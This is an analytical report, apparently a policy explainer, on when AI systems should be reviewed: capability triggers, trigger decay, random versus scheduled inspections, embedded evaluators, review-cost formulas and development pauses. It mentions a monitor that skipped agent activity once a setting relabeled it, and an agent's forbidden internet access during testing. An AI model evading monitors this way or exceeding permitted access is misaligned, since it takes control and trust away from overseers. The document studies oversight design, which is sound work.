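Suppose capability doubles every four months, and a full review and new safeguards together take two months. With quarterly quick tests, the margin must be 2.4-fold at the expected pace and 5.7-fold at twice that pace. Monthly quick tests reduce these figures to 1.7-fold and 2.8-fold. Even with constant testing, they are 1.4-fold and 2-fold, because capability keeps growing during the two months of review and safeguard work.

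Another response is to set a lower threshold that gives early warning, as Anthropic did with its two-to-eight-hour tasks. Companies can also choose the more cautious option when the evidence is unclear. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It therefore added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it hadn't established that the model needed them.

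These replies work against a faster trend and against a jump smaller than the margin, but not if a single new version goes from below the early warning to beyond the danger level. Only a gate would then catch the problem before people used the model. The replies also all need quick tests on fixed or nearly fixed dates. Stelling and colleagues are therefore right that basic testing shouldn't wait for a jump, but a surprising result can still determine when the expensive review happens.

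### Trigger decay

Brundage and colleagues warn that a metric that works this year may not work next year. This is **trigger decay**, in which the same reading no longer indicates the same level of risk.

Some triggers, such as the EU's compute threshold, are becoming too sensitive. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint also stopped distinguishing between frontier models once all the new ones could pass it.

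Other triggers stop working when the test they rely on saturates, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to rise much further. If a review is due whenever a model's score rises by 10 points, and the latest model scores 96%, no future model can trigger a review, however capable it is. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by the time of its August 2026 report. Saturation is more dangerous than a trigger that causes too many reviews, because it is harder to notice.

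Companies can respond by describing the trigger in general terms and choosing the tests later. Anthropic moved toward this in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It said such tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A general description goes out of date less easily, but outsiders can't tell whether the company has applied it correctly.

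A compromise would be to keep the numbers but give them an expiry date. Every six months, say, the company and its reviewers would check whether each test could still register a large gain. Before retiring a test, they would run it and its replacement on the same model to find which score on the new test matches the old limit.

### What counts as a material change

Many rules define their triggers with qualitative terms instead of numbers. The EU code refers to "material" changes, the three American states to "substantially" modified models, and Anthropic to "significantly" more capable ones. A developer that wants to avoid a review has some room to interpret all three terms.

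The version that an update is compared with may matter more than the adjective used to define a large enough change, such as "material". Suppose a developer improves Kestrel by 10% every month, and a change counts as material if it exceeds 50%. If each version is compared with the one before, no change is ever material, even though Kestrel is 3.1 times as capable after a year. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full review would trigger a new review at the fifth update. This method would solve most of the problem in Kwon and Casper's example of daily minor adjustments.

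Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared a model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.4, it compares the model with every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public, and an analysis in a system card (the document that accompanies a release) is enough. Each new system card can therefore raise the baseline. That is reasonable if the analysis is thorough, but a series of brief ones could let capability rise a long way between full reports.

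### Agreeing in advance which changes need review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can settle many of these arguments beforehand by approving a **predetermined change control plan**. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which could mean repeated applications for software that its maker retrains often. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency published final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

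In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result is good enough, and what risks the changes could bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

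A plan for Kestrel might allow monthly retraining on the company's own code, as long as the model still completed at most three of the ten steps in the break-in test. Command-line access would be outside the plan and would need a full review. The May training would probably have gone ahead without a full review. The August version would have failed the test, so the company would have had to stop before releasing it to customers. The AI Act's exception for planned continued learning works similarly.

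The approach suits medical software better than frontier models. A program that looks for tumors in scans has one job, and its maker can list most of the ways it might go wrong. A general-purpose model can get better at hacking when its developer meant only to improve its programming. A plan for such a model would have to set limits on test results for many dangerous abilities, as well as list the permitted kinds of change.

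Someone outside the company would also need to approve it. The FDA can reject a manufacturer's plan, but frontier model developers mostly write their own definitions of a significant change. If the break-in test became outdated, Kestrel's developer could keep making approved changes without noticing that they were no longer safe, so the approval should probably expire on a fixed date.

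## Unannounced and continuous inspection when developers can prepare or stay silent

In the pricing models, a firm wants its own price to be right, but an AI developer may not want an auditor to find out what its model can do or how well its safeguards work. The developer can prepare if it knows the audit date, and it can stay silent about a trigger if only its own staff can see that it has occurred.

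### What random dates deter

Suppose Kestrel's developer has promised to run the break-in test on every new version. Skipping the test saves it $1 million a year, and getting caught costs it $2 million. If an inspector comes at random, once every two years on average, the expected penalty is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million a year, which cancels out the saving. At any higher rate, skipping the test has an expected loss every day, because the inspector is as likely to come tomorrow as on any other day. The break-even rate is the yearly saving divided by the penalty, so doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections needed.

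Suppose the inspector comes every January 15, and the developer needs a month to catch up on its tests. It can skip them for 11 months, start work in mid-December and save about $900,000 a year. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the developer has always caught up by the time the inspector arrives and so never pays it.

Inspections on random dates are slower to discover problems. At a rate of 0.5 a year, they take two years on average to discover a problem, compared with six months under yearly review. Part of the difference is that the yearly schedule has twice as many inspections, but even one random inspection a year would take 12 months on average, as with Calvo's random timing.

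Good records reduce the need for surprise inspections. If software logs every test and staff can't edit the logs, an inspector who comes on January 15 can see that nobody tested the August version. Surprise inspections are more useful for checking things that leave little trace, such as how carefully staff read alerts on an ordinary day.

### When fixed dates, random dates or a mixture work best

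Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, built a model in which inspections both motivate a firm and inform a regulator. The firm's quality is high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when customers believe its quality is high, and they learn its actual quality only from inspections. The regulator pays for each inspection and wants the firm to make a full effort at all times.

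Effort today pays off only if quality is still high at the next inspection. The firm therefore keeps working only if

average of e^(−(*r* + λ)τ) ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ,

where τ is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the firm's discount rate, λ is the rate at which quality changes and *k* is the cost of effort. The condition has to hold at every moment, including the day after an inspection.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, *r* is 0.1, λ is 1 and *k* is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.22. If time is in years, fixed inspections can be at most 1.4 years apart, because with a longer gap the firm would slack off after each one. Random inspections can be 3.2 years apart on average, because they put the same pressure on the firm every day, whereas a fixed date puts more pressure on it than necessary as the date approaches. If the regulator cares only about effort, random inspections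 are therefore the cheapest choice.

If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed inspection dates are better than random ones. Just after an inspection, the regulator already knows the firm's quality, so a random inspection the following week would be wasted.

When both purposes matter, the regulator's best policy can be to leave the firm alone for a set time after each inspection, then inspect it with some probability, and otherwise inspect it at a random later time. In one example, from a version of the model where quality varies continuously, the quiet period lasts about two months. The firm then has roughly a one-in-four chance of being inspected immediately, and otherwise waits another nine months on average.

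Random dates become more attractive when inspections are expensive, effort is costly or its effects don't last. Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap compared with the value of the information, or when the firm cares about quality for its own sake. Varas and colleagues expect modest fines to favor fixed dates too, since they give the firm another reason to keep working, but this depends on quality changing slowly. Kestrel's developer could make up for 11 months of neglect in one month, so no fine was large enough to keep it working all year.

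By analogy, the best timing for AI inspections depends on what the inspector is checking. A regulator badly needs to know whether a model can break into networks, and the developer can't easily remove that ability before an audit, so a scheduled test works fairly well. The developer can more easily fix lax monitoring of its own AI agents just for a visit, which favors a surprise inspection.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball 2023) studies a worker who loses the job if an inspection reveals shirking. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random inspections are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Most safety work is meant to delay breakdowns, which suggests that random inspections suit it better.

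Unannounced inspection has more theory behind it than evidence from real inspections. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which injury rates fell by 9.4% at American companies that had random safety inspections, relative to companies without inspections. The experiment doesn't show whether scheduled inspections would have reduced injuries as much.

### When only the developer knows

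Many triggers depend on the developer reporting something, but inspections on fixed or random dates happen regardless. Suppose Kestrel's developer discovers privately that the August version can break into networks. If it reports this, a three-week review costs it $3 million in lost sales. If it says nothing, and inspectors come at random 0.5 times a year, they have a 14% chance of arriving in the 110 days before the next version replaces this one. Silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty exceeds about $21 million, seven times the cost of reporting.

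Whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, as would records that show a later inspector what the developer knew and when.

A regulator can also reward honest reporting. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, modeled a firm that has to stay compliant and report its own failures. They found that compliance is highest when inspections follow a fixed cycle and the regulator suspends them while the firm admits to a problem, since there is then no claim of compliance to verify. An AI regulator could similarly excuse a developer from its next routine audit if the developer promptly reported an event that triggers review.

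Wagner and Knoepfle's result suggests that regulators have less need for surprise inspections when firms can report their own violations. Varas and colleagues left self-reporting out of their model, but they expect the trade-off between fixed and random inspection dates to remain if it is included.

### Four ways to time an on-site assessment

Charnock and colleagues apply similar reasoning to **embedded assessments**, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee would, usually in the company's offices. They compare four ways to decide when an assessment takes place.

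| Timing | What sets the date | Can the developer prepare? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Agreement in each case | Yes | Long gaps, and a bias toward times when the developer expects good news |
| Periodic | The calendar | Yes | May miss the times when scrutiny matters most |
| Event-based | An agreed event | Yes, if it controls or hides the event | Relies on the developer to report it |
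| Unannounced | The evaluator | Much less | Costly to arrange at short notice |

In an unannounced assessment, the developer would know evaluators might come within an agreed period, but not on which day. Inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British food businesses already work this way. Such visits are harder to arrange at an AI company, where evaluators need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and staff might have to pause a large training run.

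If evaluators agree to inspect on one random day in each calendar year, they take an average of seven months to find a problem, only a month longer than with a fixed yearly date. But if they come in March, the developer knows nobody will return before January. Fully random dates, still averaging one inspection a year, remove this predictable gap but raise the average delay to 12 months.

Charnock and colleagues would rather have evaluators present all the time. A permanent team could investigate changes as they happen, without renegotiating access for each visit, and could check later whether a fix still worked. It could also examine a model during training. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier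 in development.

Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely made it look bad. A named senior employee would have to oversee the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body.

Charnock and colleagues concede several drawbacks. Evaluators would see trade secrets, some by accident. Their findings could embarrass the company or end up in court, and the researchers think developers will mostly have to accept this risk. Developers would have to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, while the few qualified evaluation groups would have to move staff from other work, including tests before release. Where a company's systems change slowly, periodic visits might give much the same assurance with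 fewer resources. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh the drawbacks. But when they wrote, there had been only two embedded assessments of frontier developers, both short.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first was METR's exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. Besides the bug involving helper agents, the evaluator found that the company's monitoring system checked only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting relabeled an agent's activity, and the monitor then skipped it.

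METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An outside test would probably have missed it. A trigger based on the monitor's alerts would also have missed it, because an unmonitored agent doesn't set off alerts.

Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report doesn't describe any formal procedure for handling a refusal. The exercise was also a one-off, with a second visit only tentatively planned. It shows that an insider's view can reveal hidden flaws, but the first visit may have found the ones that were easiest to find.

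### What the companies have done since

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on all frontier companies to do the same. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.

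Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

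Redaction removed a lot from METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but METR was still free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether those conclusions depended significantly on redacted material.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, Accenture might not meet the open letter's condition about other business.

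On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more limited program with four organizations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to study the company's alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

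The terms are stricter than an employee's access would suggest. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise, and many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Apollo and Transluce visits also have end dates, so they aren't the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

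### Inspectors who stay

Three American industries have had resident inspectors for years. Every nuclear plant has at least two, and federal examiners work permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In slaughterhouses, workers can't slaughter or dress an animal for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops without one. Nuclear and bank inspectors watch an operation that is already running, and METR's team at Anthropic is closer to that model.

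The six METR evaluators exceed the minimum number of inspectors at a nuclear plant, but a reactor changes much more slowly than an AI company's systems. Placing six evaluators at each of five leading developers would require 30 people, not counting the extra staff needed for rotation.

Rotation matters because inspectors who stay for years may come to like the people they inspect, or hope to work for them. Nuclear inspectors have to rotate, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring was hard to find without that knowledge. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues could check the findings instead.

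In AI, some inspectors are close to developers before an inspection starts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

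METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, while a bank can't dismiss its federal examiners.

### What continuous access does to the lag

A resident team wouldn't have to wait for an audit date. In Kestrel's case, that would cut the lag from 197 days to 30, or to 16 if the evaluators already knew the company's systems and could finish the audit in one week instead of three.

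This assumes the evaluators notice the change at once. Suppose six evaluators work in pairs, each pair spends two weeks on a system, and the company has 30 systems to check. A full round takes 20 weeks, so a change in one system waits ten weeks on average for review unless something draws attention to it sooner. Although the team is always there, it reviews each system periodically and still needs triggers to decide where to look.

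Evidence can be hard to interpret even with access. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain about it.

A resident evaluator may not shorten the decision stage. OpenAI's staff saw the forbidden internet access in May and let the test continue in June. A resident evaluator could have raised this with senior managers, but OpenAI would still have made the decision unless the agreement gave evaluators the power to stop a test.

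People outside the company would wait longer. With quarterly reports, they would learn of a finding about 46 days after the evaluators did, on average. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but if it delayed each report by 30 days, the average wait would rise to 76 days. Charnock and colleagues propose that, as embedded assessments mature, evaluators take particularly serious unresolved concerns to a government body, which then wouldn't have to wait for the published report.

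## Combining dates and triggers: how often to review, and what to halt meanwhile

Even evaluators who work inside a company full time have to decide which systems to check on a schedule and which to check only when an event triggers a review. The best mix depends on what a review costs, how much harm an unreviewed capability jump does and how many jumps the triggers miss. A simple cost formula can combine these factors, but no published study seems to apply it to AI oversight, so its results here are illustrative.

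### The cost of reviewing on fixed dates

Suppose Kestrel's abilities jump λ times a year, at random moments. Each review costs *c*, and each jump does harm at a rate of *h* a year until a review puts it right. With a review every *T* years, the reviews cost *c*/*T* a year. A jump waits *T*/2 on average, so the harm comes to λ*hT*/2 a year. The total is

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*)). At that interval, reviews cost exactly as much as the harm done while jumps wait for them.

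If Kestrel has two capability jumps a year, a review costs $1 million, and each unreviewed jump does $1 million of harm a month, the best interval between reviews is about 3.5 months.

| Interval between reviews | Reviews, $ million a year | Harm, $ million a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.0 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 3.5 months (best) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
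| 12 months | 1.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. A regulator could therefore choose a reasonable interval from rough estimates, which matters because nobody has good figures for λ or *h*. But with a yearly review, the total is almost twice that of the best schedule here, and nearly all of it is harm.

### Adding triggers that miss some jumps

Suppose a trigger catches every jump and a review begins one month later. Each jump costs $1 million in harm and $1 million for the review, so two jumps a year cost $4.0 million. This total and the fixed-date total both leave out harm during the review, because a review takes equally long either way.

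If the triggers miss a share *p* of jumps, the company needs a backstop review to find the rest. The yearly cost becomes

4(1 − *p*) + *c*/*T* + *p*λ*hT*/2.

The best backstop interval is the best periodic interval divided by √*p*, and the total is then 4(1 − *p*) + √(48*p*).

| Share of jumps the triggers miss | Best backstop interval | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No backstop needed | 4.0 |
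| 10% | 11 months | 5.8 |
| 25% | 7 months | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5 months | 6.9 |
| All | 3.5 months | 6.9 |

Triggers that miss a tenth of capability jumps lose about 60% of their advantage over fixed dates, because the company must also pay for backstop reviews and each missed jump goes unreviewed for months until the next one. If they miss half, they have almost no advantage left.

More generally, suppose fixed dates alone cost *b* a year and perfect triggers cost a smaller amount *a*. Triggers with a backstop are then cheaper than dates alone as long as the share of jumps the triggers miss is below (*b*/*a* − 1)², which is 54% in the example. If *b* is at least twice *a*, triggers are worth adding even if they miss most jumps.

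A yearly backstop, like the Illinois audit, would be about right for a company whose triggers missed 8% of jumps. If they missed 25%, triggers with a yearly backstop would cost $7.0 million, slightly more than reviewing every 3.5 months without triggers. Nobody knows what share of jumps any AI company's triggers miss. A high share is plausible, since a trigger based only on new versions would have missed two of the three changes to Kestrel in the invented year.

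### What would change the answer

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. If harm starts slowly and speeds up as more people discover the new ability, long waits are worse and the backstop has to come sooner. If harm per day rises steadily from zero and triggers miss 25% of jumps, the best backstop interval is 1.6 times the periodic interval rather than twice.

It also assumes that the timing of jumps is unrelated to the review dates. If the developer times every jump for just after a review, the best schedule is a review every 2.4 months, and fixed dates alone cost $9.8 million. Triggers would then look better than fixed dates, unless the developer also hid the triggering events.

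The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time. The last column gives the share of jumps that triggers can miss before fixed dates alone become as cheap as dates and triggers combined.

| Change to the example | Best interval, dates alone | Cost, dates alone | Cost, perfect triggers | Share triggers can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 months | 6.9 | 4.0 | 54% |
| A quarter of the harm | 7 months | 3.5 | 2.5 | 15% |
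| Four times the harm | 1.7 months | 13.9 | 10.0 | 15% |
| One jump every two years | 7 months | 3.5 | 1.0 | Any share below 100% |
| One jump every two months | 2 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | None |
| Review starts after a week, not a month | 3.5 months | 6.9 | 2.5 | Any share below 100% |

A trigger with a one-month delay has the strongest case when harm is moderate, and the main example happens to use the level most favorable to it. When a jump does $4 million of harm a month, that much harm occurs before a triggered review begins. When harm is low, triggers are wasteful because each jump gets its own review, while a scheduled review can deal with several at once.

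Triggers are best when capability jumps are rare, and they work much better if reviewers can start quickly. Triggers that miss 25% of jumps but have a one-week delay cost $5.3 million, less than triggers that miss 10% but take a month. A company that can afford only one improvement might do better to keep a review team on call than to buy more tests.

Each false alarm adds a $1 million review. Perfect triggers cost less than fixed dates until there are 2.9 false alarms a year. That limit falls to 1.1 a year if the triggers miss 10% of jumps, and to about one every two years if they miss 25%. In the earlier example of 212 benchmarks with a 1% error rate each, a company with a new model every 110 days could have as many as 2.9 false alarms a year, which would eliminate even perfect triggers' advantage. The obvious remedy is to run a quick, cheap test after each alarm, and a full review only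 if the test confirms the problem. However, an unnecessary full review might find a jump that the triggers missed.

### Whichever comes sooner

Anthropic's first policy and Naver's both call for a test after a set time or a set amount of progress, whichever comes first. Under rules like these, the set time usually starts again after each review.

With a seven-month limit and triggers that miss 25% of jumps, restarting the clock reduces reviews from about 3.2 a year to 2.6. If every review is thorough enough to find earlier jumps as well as the one that triggered it, the yearly cost falls from $6.5 million to about $5.6 million.

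Restarting the seven-month clock after a triggered review can delay full reviews if the triggered review is narrow. Suppose a new tool triggers a review that looks only at the tool. If each such review restarts the clock, full reviews end up 11 months apart on average, with no upper limit on the gap. A narrow review should not change the backstop date.

The wording of an interval can also allow longer gaps than it suggests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conducts some inspections "every four years". Its inspection manual defines this as at least once in each fixed block of four yearly cycles, not once in any four-year period. An inspection at the start of one block and another at the end of the next would be almost eight years apart.

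### How often auditors can come back

The cost of a review includes the time of the people under review, which is easy to leave out of a budget. Gomez and colleagues think this time limits how often audits can happen as much as the number of auditors does. If counting staff time raised the cost of Kestrel's review from $1 million to $4 million, the best interval between periodic reviews would double to seven months.

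Gomez and colleagues write that internal auditors, who work for a company but report to its board, usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Quarterly or six-monthly audits are rare, even in dangerous industries. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the fastest-changing risks, or for a period after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability. An event would then change the interval as well as prompt a review. This makes sense under the formula if the event suggests that more jumps are coming. If jumps became four times as frequent, the interval should be half as long.

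Auditors can also revise their plans more often than they carry out audits. Professional standards require them to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends revisiting those risks every quarter. In Kestrel's case, an auditor who just asked in April what had changed since January would have heard about the web browser and could have scheduled the next audit sooner.

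Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews for surprises, which take six to eight weeks and offer more limited assurance than a full audit. That is quick for an auditor, but a jump that causes $1 million of harm a month would cause $1.4 million to $1.8 million during the review.

Automated auditing could make reviews much cheaper, because software would collect logs and reports without repeated requests to staff. If it cut the cost of a review by three-quarters, the best periodic interval would be half as long, and triggers that missed more than 15% of jumps would no longer be worth adding. But the software costs a lot to set up and maintain, and someone has to audit it too.

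For companies that can't yet host evaluators all the time, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic visits that last as long as the work requires, with return visits after serious incidents or material changes. They regard this as a temporary arrangement, not an equal alternative to continuous assessment. They also suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company, which would reduce the cost of each visit and the delay before it.

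### What nuclear inspectors do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined scheduled and triggered inspections of nuclear plants since 2000. Every reactor gets baseline inspections, and the NRC adds more when a plant has problems. In 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the program were in the top performance category and had only baseline inspections, which take thousands of hours per reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The other five had one or two unresolved issues of low safety significance, so they got additional inspections, and inspectors followed up on the repairs.

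So even with working triggers, most reactors get only the scheduled baseline inspections. These inspections also reveal some of the problems that lead the NRC to add extra ones.

In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites better plant performance, advances in technology, and directions from Congress and the president.

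The cost formula can show how large these improvements would have to be. Yearly spending on reviews at the best interval is √(*c*λ*h*/2), so a 38% cut would be right if the expected harm from problems had fallen by 62%, or if each inspection had become 62% cheaper. The best interval would be longer if plants had become safer, but shorter if inspections had become cheaper. In a September letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety.

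The NRC sends a team on a fixed schedule to check how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a slide deck by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, lists a change in the inspection's timing from "reactive" to once every three years, and in its effort from zero to 35 hours a year. A plant that is bad at noticing problems will report few of them, so an inspection that waits for a report might never happen. The same reasoning applies to reviews of how an AI company monitors its own agents.

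AI regulators can't copy the nuclear intervals. The NRC had 25 years of records on a slowly changing fleet of reactors, so it had some basis for inspecting less. A few years without incidents at an AI company would be much weaker evidence about the next model.

### Letting a forecast set the date

Review dates don't have to be evenly spaced. Companies that follow the European Commission's code already have to forecast when they will reach a higher risk tier. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made jointly with other companies. The company has to state its assumptions and uncertainties.

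A company could use these estimates to schedule its tests. Suppose forecasters expect Kestrel to be able to break into networks unaided in 12 months, with a standard deviation of four months. To test before the chance that Kestrel has this ability reaches 10%, the company would have to do so within about seven months. If the standard deviation were two months, it could wait more than nine. More precise forecasts would therefore let the company review less often, but it would have to update them whenever it changed its training plans.

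How much this helps depends on how precise the forecasts are. Suppose Kestrel still averages two jumps a year, but forecasters can tell that jumps will be seven times as frequent in one half of the year as in the other. Scheduling more reviews in the busy half lowers the cost of fixed dates only slightly, from $6.9 million to $6.3 million. If forecasters could instead identify a five-week period with 90% of the year's jumps, the cost would fall to about $4.2 million, almost as low as with perfect triggers. A company's own release plans might be that precise, but public forecasts of AI progress aren't, since in 2025 and 2026 they were off by many months in both directions.

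Optimistic mistakes cost more. If the company expects the quiet rate and gets the busy one, it loses $4.7 million a year compared with the best schedule. In the opposite case it loses $1.8 million, mostly on unnecessary reviews. A company also has a reason to predict that dangerous models are far away, since that postpones its next review. Joint estimates would reduce the effect of one company's bias, though all the companies might share the same bias. It is probably safest to use a forecast to bring a review forward from its backstop date, not to push it back.

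### What stops while reviewers work

When harm comes within days, reviews set by date or by trigger are too slow unless the developer halts some activities in the meantime. A **standstill** is a rule that forbids a developer to do certain things until a review ends or a set time has passed. One example is a gate before release, but a developer might also suspend employees' use of a model, its use in research or the training of its successor.

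A halt is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds the cost of the halt. In the previous section, a three-week review of Kestrel cost $3 million in lost sales. At that rate, stopping all sales for a month would cost over $4 million and prevent $1 million of harm, so it wouldn't be justified even if the jump were certain. Suppose removing only command-line access would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $200,000 a month. This narrower halt would be worthwhile if the alarm had at least a 22% chance of being real. Narrow halts can therefore start on weaker evidence, before a full review has confirmed the jump.

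*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period before developers use new models internally. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many AI agents work together, take longer to find. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

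Under the proposal, training could continue during the wait, because halting it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Research would also continue during a halt, so developers could catch up faster afterward.

### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic announced several pauses of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps toward rules he wants Congress to adopt. One halts general releases until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

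Two other measures have set lengths. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this an experiment that may grow longer. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay; the main reasons, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

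Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, which have wide uncertainty.

| What stops | For how long | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
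| Use of each new model in capabilities research | 14 days | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| The same, under the law Amodei proposes | 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The figure is small because the delay stops only one input to progress, and only once, while the rest of the company's research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because the estimate assumes Anthropic repeats it for every new model as AI takes over more of the research. The estimate for the proposed law assumes, generously in Lifland's view, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

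Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would gain at most 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Amodei answers such critics that a company can't go much slower alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

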